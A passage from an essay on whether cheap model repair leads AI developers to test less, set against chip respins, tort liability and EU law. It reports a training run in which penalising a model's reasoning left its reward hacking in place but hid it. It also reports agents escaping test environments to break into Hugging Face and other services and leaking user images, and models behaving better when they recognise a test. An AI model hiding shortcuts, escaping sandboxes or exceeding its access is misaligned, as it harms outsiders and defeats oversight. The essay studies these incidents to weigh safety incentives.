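A repair can also make a fault harder to notice, as Google found in a training run it analysed for its Gemini 4 Argon model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning during that run. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a programming model might write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer.

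The model's reasoning soon looked much better. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The passage that Cheng quotes from Google's report adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. If those signs rose in proportion to the shortcuts themselves, the figures imply the following:

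| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Frequency of words about shortcuts (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

Unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. A developer who judged by the words in the last row would have concluded that the training had cut the problem by more than half, when the problem had grown by about a quarter.

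Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty, rather than ordinary training, made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. The finding comes from a small run that was not part of any model Google released and was not an attempt to repair a product. But post-training corrects faults in the same way, by lowering the score of responses that look bad to a grader. If the grader can see only a sign of the fault, training may remove the sign and leave the fault. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

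Such hidden faults may become harder to detect. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks developers can rely less and less on reading a model's chain of thought. Pachocki wrote that advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate what they write there, and that models can now complete some complicated tasks without writing any reasoning.

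The full cost of a repair therefore includes checking whether it worked. After a change to the Pentium 4, Intel's engineers could repeat their proofs about the arithmetic circuits to confirm that the proven properties still held. Post-training can alter billions of weights at once, and nobody can prove that the retrained model is free of the original fault or a new one. The developer can only run more tests, which may miss a fault that training has taught the model to conceal.

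### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased OpenAI model were involved. The agents had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of material to help complete an internal test. They also broke into four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

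The agents were working on OpenAI's own tests, so the company had no product to roll back. Testing sufficiently capable agents can itself do harm. First silicon, by contrast, can be full of faults without hurting anyone outside the laboratory, so a chip company can sensibly tape out a design that will probably fail. An AI developer that tests for longer before release may protect its customers and still endanger other people, unless it also secures the test environment.

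Securing that environment was slow and expensive. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut it down. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The company also had another reason to pause, so the break-in doesn't account for all of the expense and delay. Early evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy.

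Despite the improvements, on 20 September another agent under test reached the internet without permission and queried a public chatbot, according to Kahn (2026), *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, and this time also stopped using them internally. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Later that month, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI expects to have to pause again as AI develops, according to Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

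OpenAI has not published a total cost. Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is less than a 3 nm mask set. The pauses may have cost more. If they had left the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips completely idle, each day would have cost $4.8 million. At that rate, the two weeks in the summer and the six days between the second announcement and the restart would have cost $96 million, more than two mask sets.

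That is an upper limit for a cluster of that size, because OpenAI continued with smaller runs, other research and product work, and could have moved chips to them. It also excludes any loss from releasing later models late, and delay is usually the larger part of the cost of a chip respin. Some of the expense is permanent. Besides the 20% overhead for monitoring, OpenAI has moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources away from training, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s interview with OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen.

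The pauses resemble a respin in that the company that made the mistake lost time and had to pay for the correction. But a chip company can't sell a chip that doesn't work, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume. It also had these losses only after its agents had harmed other people. Kahn reports that in some incidents that came to light later, the agents had put private images from ChatGPT users on the internet. OpenAI can stop the agents from doing that again, but it can't make anyone who has copied the images delete or forget them.

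Others also had to deal with the consequences. Chen described the known escapes as accidents from one cluster of testing in May and June, under procedures that OpenAI had since dropped, but by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Australian government said that OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system. If 100 organisations each spent $100,000 investigating, the total would be $10 million, about as much as OpenAI's own investigation cost. OpenAI would pay none of that unless it offered to or a court ordered it to. California has since sued the company over the attack.

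## Do AI developers check less because repair is cheap?

The chip industry has the Siemens survey, but no regular survey measures how much AI developers test. Most of the public evidence comes from outside testers, who see only part of the work, and from developers' reports about themselves. At OpenAI, at least, testing before release became much quicker as models became more capable. It is harder to tell whether cheap repair is the reason, because several other pressures would have the same effect.

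### From six months to ten working days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests. According to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but now had days, sometimes less than a week. The tests had also become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster.

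That reply is partly right. A developer can run thousands of automated tests at the same time, so the number of days is a poor guide to the number of tests. Time matters more for work that is hard to automate, such as exploring a model by hand, following up an odd result or devising a new test. The testers who felt that OpenAI's GPT-4o update was slightly off were doing this kind of work.

Some outside testers still had little time in 2026. In June METR (2026), a non-profit that studies AI agents, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do. The tasks were not hard enough to show one. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

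For the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR access for ten business days (METR, 2026). It also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work and could edit its summary before publication.

Ten business days is more than OpenAI's testers reportedly had in 2025, but far less than six months. Outsiders do only part of the testing, and 212 benchmarks suggest that Anthropic runs many tests itself. Frequent releases, which are possible only because redeployment is cheap, also limit how long any test can last. METR published its two summaries 12 weeks apart, so a six-month test of Mythos 5 that began in June would have ended about three months after METR reported on that model's successor.

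Outsiders have also gained access in other ways. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part, of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Studies like this examine a company's models and safeguards over a period, so they do not have to fit into the days before a release.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

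Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and argues that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe is low. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low".

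Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

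METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

If a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, its safety is little evidence that the next one will be safe. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. That month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

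METR had found a similar gap between conclusion and evidence in Anthropic's previous report, from February. In that report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low, citing as evidence a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

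METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a whole field. Some of this evidence that the model was safe to release existed only because it was already public. A company that plans for several respins also learns from early versions of its product, but it keeps those versions in the laboratory.

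### What the developers have paid for

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the company has taken safety steps that were very costly commercially. He listed them in October 2026 in reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the list, which includes a delay to Mythos, strict filters against biological weapons, long public reports and support for California's AI safety law. Mowshowitz agreed that these steps came at substantial cost, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to take several of them.

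Only some items on the list involve checking. Filters limit the damage a model can do but do not reveal its faults, and a company can support a safety law while testing its own models badly. The delay to Mythos is the closest equivalent to spending longer on a chip before tapeout, because a developer loses sales while it holds back a finished model.

Anthropic's largest known search for faults came after something had gone wrong. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

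Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, 3,400 times as many. A preliminary scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Evidently, a company can check at this scale when AI does most of the reading. A similar search in January might have found the fourth incident seven months earlier.

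Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both Anthropic and OpenAI also slowed some of their training after the incidents of 2026. These decisions were expensive, so developers do pay for safety. But the training slowdowns and the largest search came after failures, whereas the cost of a respin gives chip designers a reason to check before a failure happens.

### Do open-weight models get more testing?

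If cheap repair makes developers check less, we would expect them to check open-weight models more carefully than models on their own servers, because they cannot recall downloaded copies. OpenAI allows a rare comparison of the two within one company, because it released an open-weight model a few months after the report that it had cut testing to days.

OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model in mid-July 2025, but on 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release to allow more safety tests. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (BGR, *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, added that "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not later withdraw it from service (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI released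 the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks late.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss included deliberate attempts to make the model dangerous, a method that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a model OpenAI already offered on its own servers, and o3 was below the level that OpenAI's safety policy called "High".

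The *Financial Times* had reported in April that OpenAI had done such fine-tuning tests only in a limited way, on an older and weaker model, and had not published results for its newer ones. So OpenAI seems to have tested a weaker open-weight model harder than some of its stronger hosted models. It also delayed the release despite pressure from competitors. Phillips's *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* describes an open-source movement led by Chinese companies. This is the best evidence that the difficulty of repair affects how much a developer checks, and the people responsible gave that as their reason.

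The comparison has a weakness, though, because OpenAI may have had other reasons to check the open-weight model more carefully. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, so a realistic test has to include retrained versions. OpenAI would have needed that test even if it could have recalled every copy. The choice of test may therefore reflect what attackers can do with the weights, although Altman linked the delay to the lack of a recall. The model was also OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years, and an unfamiliar kind of release may get extra attention.

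OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to existing dangers. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. An attacker gains little from one more model of similar ability, but by this reasoning each developer's release makes the next one easier to justify.

Other open-weight developers do not fit the pattern. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, examined seven companies for its *AI Safety Index* and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for abilities that could lead to large-scale harm. All three kept their leading models on their own servers. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which had published the weights of their leading models, were among the four that did not report such tests.

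Open-weight developers can run safety tests. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta reported giving pairs of volunteers six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with the model's help, and finding no significant benefit from the model. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported testing for harmful answers and acknowledged that others could retrain the model to remove its safety training.

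Outsiders can also test open weights without the developer's permission, and METR evaluated gpt-oss-120b and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). But if they find a problem after the release, the developer can't recall the weights.

The comparison between companies is not a clean test, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had some of the most capable models and more money than most of their rivals, and a company may do tests that it does not publish. But the comparison shows that a developer can make an irreversible release without publishing unusually thorough tests.

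One reason may be that a developer whose published model turns out to help attackers has no repair to pay for, because repair is impossible, whereas a chip company has to pay for a respin. The harm to other people may be permanent, but the developer loses money only if customers, investors or courts make it pay. A disaster with gpt-oss could have damaged OpenAI's large business selling access to its hosted models. A company that gave away its best model might have had less to lose.

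### Competition to release first

Cheap repair alone cannot explain why OpenAI's testing became shorter between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI could already change a hosted model's instructions within hours in 2023, so the quickest repairs were about as cheap then as in 2025. Competition increased over that period, and City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the companies OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. Automated testing also improved, and the shorter tests could reflect both changes.

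Competition also reduces checking partly because repair is cheap. Chip companies race each other too, but none can win with a chip that won't start. An AI developer can release a flawed model, gain customers and improve the model while they use it. Competition gives the developer a reason to hurry, and cheap repair limits its losses if the rushed model has flaws. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to observe a leading developer with no serious rivals, or one whose hosted models were expensive to change.

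### Harm that falls on outsiders

AI developers spend money to prevent some harm that may never cost them anything, perhaps because their staff care about it or because they fear regulation. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested for malicious use, whose victims are often outsiders, but not for the sycophancy that affected its own users. Developers who test models with malicious fine-tuning are also looking mainly for dangers to other people. If developers cared only about their own losses, they would test mainly for faults that hurt paying customers.

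Poorly secured test environments are better evidence that developers neglect harm to outsiders. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, note that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments. In Anthropic's case, one outside partner had built all the tests involved. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet.

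This failure also helps narrow down the explanations. The requirement was simple (no internet access), and trying to open a web page from inside the environment could have revealed the connection. The mistake therefore can't be explained by a missing specification or a weak test, but it could be explained by haste, cheap repair, ordinary carelessness, or the fact that others would suffer the harm.

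Anthropic's own report describes other lapses that were not caused by any unsolved problem in testing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a case of unmonitored agents having unrestricted access to sensitive resources. The August commentary mentions a gap in the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse that went unnoticed for eleven months.

### No specification, and weak tests

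For many of the most serious questions, nobody can write a requirement as clear as "no internet access". Engineers can check a chip's multiplier against the rules of arithmetic, but they have no comparable definition of a model that will never try to escape human control. A risk rating of "low" doesn't give testers a number to compare with a result. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring this risk, and that companies' claims about it are too vague to confirm or disprove.

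If missing specifications limit checking, we would expect developers to test most where they can recognise a right answer. The 212 benchmark scores for Mythos 5.1 fit this prediction, since they measure what the model can do, whereas METR found the evidence on misalignment much less convincing. But high scores also help a company sell its model, so it would have reason to run benchmarks even with a perfect specification of safe behaviour.

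Weak tests can also discourage spending, as they did for the chip company in the small model. Several of the tests in use seem weak. METR could not establish an upper limit for Mythos 5 even with its hardest tasks. According to the August commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

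Another problem with testing a model's intentions is that the model may behave better when it recognises a test. This was METR's (2026) main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic's August report lists the same problem among its limitations. Cotra adds that training may simply have taught models to do well on the published alignment tests.

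These weaknesses are a good reason not to judge a developer by how many tests it runs. But they don't explain why outside testers get so little time, since METR expected more time and information to improve its answer. Developers also have some control over how good their methods are. OpenAI had more reason to worry about gpt-oss, which it could not withdraw after release, than about a model it could, and it put considerable effort into a worst-case test. When more is at stake, a company has a reason to improve its tests as well as run more of them, as Intel did with formal proof.

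### Do developers already have enough to lose?

Developers can reply that a serious failure would cost them far more than a repair, because customers would leave and investors would sell. City AM described OpenAI as a $300 billion company in April 2025. A failure that lowered its value by 1% would cost its owners $3 billion, the price of 75 mask sets at $40 million each.

In the earlier small model, with effective checks, a loss of $3 billion would justify spending $57 million on checking, more than twice the chip company's budget, and leave a 0.3% chance that a fault gets through. If serious failures damaged AI developers' reputations as reliably as broken chips lead to respins, AI developers would already have a stronger incentive to check than chip companies do.

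Market pressure does not seem to be a very reliable check on developers. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days of its release, when users could see the fault. But Anthropic published its assessment of the four break-ins on 9 September 2026, had filed to go public by late October and did so in November. Investors might have paid more for the shares if the incidents had never happened, but the incidents did not stop the sale. Customers who wanted to punish Anthropic for unsafe testing could not simply switch to OpenAI, because its agents had also attacked outsiders.

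Failures also hurt a developer's reputation only if people hear about them, so a developer that looks harder for its own mistakes may have more to disclose. While preparing records to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed, and it disclosed the fourth incident. A company concerned only with its image might have preferred not to look. In this case, an outside review led to checking that fear of bad publicity alone had not.

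Customers and investors can reward careful checking only if they can judge it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data and let it publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The commercial reason is understandable, but the redactions leave customers and investors with little evidence for comparing different developers' checks.

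## Could liability and insurance make failures costly to AI developers?

Tort law, the law of wrongful injuries, lets people seek compensation from an AI developer that harmed them, even if they are not its customers or investors and have no contract with it. In the small model, a fault that does $500 million of external harm costs its maker $2 million if nobody sues, and $502 million if every victim sues and wins.

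Most of these claims are for negligence, which means that the victim must show that the firm didn't take reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a test that the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. In the version economists use, a firm is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it would lower the chance of an accident, and L is the loss from the accident. Suppose a $1 million test would cut the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. The test would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so skipping it is negligent. A developer that ran the test and had the accident anyway would owe nothing.

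Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite. The law calls such activities abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and can put others at great risk even when people take care. Weil puts developing the most advanced AI in the same category.

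The choice between negligence and strict liability matters more for AI than for most products. Under negligence, a court has to decide which tests a careful developer would have run, and METR's disagreements with Anthropic show how unsettled that is. Strict liability leaves that decision to the developer, who knows the model best. The developer also pays for accidents that no existing test would have prevented, which gives it a reason to invent better tests, start with fewer users or not release the model at all.

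Punitive damages are a sum beyond compensation, meant to punish and deter. American courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct.

### What CrowdStrike owed

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. Its software runs in the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so someone had to restart each one in a special mode and delete a file. Correcting the update was quick and cheap for CrowdStrike, but repairing the computers was slower and more expensive for its customers, closer to Intel's replacement of Cougar Point.

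According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the faulty update relied on 21 input values but the software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read a value that wasn't there. Earlier tests had let the twenty-first value match anything, which hid the mismatch, and the program that validated updates also had a bug. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, but it sent this kind of update, which it classed as data rather than code, to everyone at once. If it had started with 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

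Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines estimated its own loss at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said its contract with Delta capped its liability at less than $10 million. Delta sued in October 2024, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence, which such caps often don't cover. Air passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, sued separately, and a federal judge dismissed their case.

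CrowdStrike nonetheless changed its release process within weeks, without a court order. It began to send these updates in stages, let customers choose when to receive them, added the missing checks and hired outside reviewers. Its shares had fallen 11% on the day of the outage, and its customers were large businesses that could see whose software had crashed their computers. As with GPT-4o's sycophancy, market pressure probably worked because the fault was so visible.

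### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products, and they can't use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person. It lists software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985, and lawyers had disputed whether that one applied to software (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Since large AI developers release new models every few months, most of what they sell should soon come under the new rules.

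A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product was still under its control. The ability to send updates counts as control. A developer that hosts its own model can always update it, so it remains responsible for each new version. If an update like GPT-4o's sycophantic one caused a medically recognised psychological injury, the developer could not defend itself by showing that the original model had been safe. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

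Developers of open-weight models may face less liability, although nobody can recall the models once they are released. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that publishes weights to promote its business probably couldn't rely on that exclusion. It could argue that it has no control over downloaded copies, and that a defect arose when somebody retrained the model. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it to others takes on the manufacturer's liability, but a victim is unlikely to get compensation from someone who is anonymous or has no money.

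Another defence may weaken the incentive to develop better tests. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. No good test exists for many of the faults that worry AI researchers. A developer can't rely on the defence just because it didn't know about a published test, but it gains nothing under this rule by being the first to make a fault discoverable. Member states may drop the defence, and Finland does not apply it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

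The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive does not cover money lost by an AI agent. CrowdStrike's corporate customers would have gained almost nothing from the directive, and neither would Hugging Face, which is also a company. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was also unreleased, and a manufacturer has a complete defence if it has neither marketed a product nor put it into service.

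The directive makes proof easier for people who can claim. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions, and good test records would help, so it has a reason to test and record the results even before anyone sues.

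Member states have to pass their own laws to put the directive into effect, and many are late. With less than four months left before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Januschewsky reports that Germany published its law on 27 October, and Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) adds Slovakia, bringing the total to at least five. The tracker's entries from late November list Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally can't use the directive against a private company, although Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively.

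The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a replacement in October 2026, and that one of them wanted it to cover development and testing. The centre-right replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have made harm during testing part of the debate.

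### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Its claims are for unfair business practices and public nuisance (interference with rights that a community shares), not negligence. These claims don't require the state to be a victim itself, and they let it act for people who don't know that anything happened to them.

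Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed 27. Eighty violations would cost the two defendants $400,000 together, or 1% of the price of a $40 million mask set. Counting one violation for each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack would bring the penalty to $3.5 million. California courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a separate violation, and on that basis the penalty would equal the price of the mask set if 8,000 people were misled.

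The claim for profits may yield little, since the attack happened during testing and earned OpenAI nothing directly. The court order California seeks could cost the company far more if it slowed research, as the pauses of 2026 did. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If other laboratories do share the problem, a judgment against OpenAI would also be a warning to them.

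When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, at least eight other states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's claims include negligence and strict liability, and the state is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The complaint also seeks to make Altman personally liable. If that succeeded, the cost would fall on a person who decides when a model is ready and who could not pass it on to shareholders.

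### A developer that ran out of money

The cases against Character.AI, which let users talk to invented characters, have gone further. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. His mother sued that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. In January 2026 the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms.

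Character.AI had already changed its product by then, barring under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Regulators and the press were also pressing the company, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone, but the threat of liability can clearly affect a developer before any verdict. Even so, the change came 21 months after the boy's death.

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced its bankruptcy. It had once been worth more than $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December the company said a buyer had bid just over $32 million for the platform at auction, subject to court approval. People with unpaid claims have to share what the sale raises with the company's other creditors, and in sales of this kind the buyer usually takes the business free of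 most old debts. In August 2024, two months before the first of these suits, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hire its founders, and most of that went to shareholders rather than staying in the company.

Liability led this developer to change its product, but perhaps came too late to compensate everyone the company may have harmed. Families who settled were fortunate that Google was also a defendant. A start-up that expects to be sold or bankrupt before a case ends has much less reason to fear liability.

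### Weil's proposal for uninsurable risks

Bankruptcy is a much bigger problem when the harm is catastrophic. A company worth $300 billion that did $10 trillion of damage could pay at most 3% of it, and a disaster that killed everyone would leave no plaintiffs. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters like these, where compensation isn't feasible. Ordinary damages therefore leave out most of the risk. He proposes that courts charge developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in cases about smaller accidents.

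Suppose a certain kind of accident does $50 million of harm, and for every 10,000 such accidents, one catastrophe with the same origin does $10 trillion. Spread over the 10,000 accidents, the catastrophe adds $1 billion to each. A court that followed Weil would charge the developer $1.05 billion after an accident instead of $50 million. In the small model, at k = 0.1, this raises the best spending on checks from $16.1 million to $46.5 million and cuts the chance of an escape from 20% to about 1%.

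The damages would apply only where the least expensive ways to prevent the accident would also tend to prevent the catastrophe. Weil acknowledges that developers might otherwise work hard to eliminate "warning shots", the small accidents that reveal a problem, while doing little about the large risk. Google's training run, in which the model kept taking shortcuts after a penalty stopped it from mentioning them, shows how easily this could happen.

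Weil also wants strict liability. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that current American law fails mainly by requiring proof of negligence and by tightly limiting punitive damages. He calls his remedies much more controversial than his account of existing law.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but victims still have to prove what caused their loss. OpenAI's records showed whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. An attacker who uses a downloaded model leaves no such records with the model's developer, and could often have found the same help elsewhere. Under Weil's proposal, a court would also have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true odds in the example were one in 1,000 rather than one in 10,000, the right award would be about $10 billion, and no court has the data to tell which figure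 is correct.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that accidents which share a cause with catastrophes may be hard to find, and that the damages would be so noisy a signal that developers may not take more care. It also warns that courts might find the damages unconstitutional. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable, and the example needs an award of twenty times. At nine times, the developer would pay $500 million in all, which would still justify spending $39.1 million on checks and leave a 2% chance of an escape. A capped award would still lead to much of the checking that the full award would, because spending on checks depends on the logarithm of the stake.

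For the same reason, delay weakens the incentive less than one might expect. If the developer were certain to pay the $1.05 billion in five years, a 10% discount rate would lower its optimal spending from $46.5 million to $41.8 million. Doubt about the outcome matters more. If the developer also had only a 20% chance of losing, its optimal spending would fall to $25.7 million, almost exactly the chip company's budget in the earlier example. The calculation doesn't account for managers who expect to have left before the payment is due.

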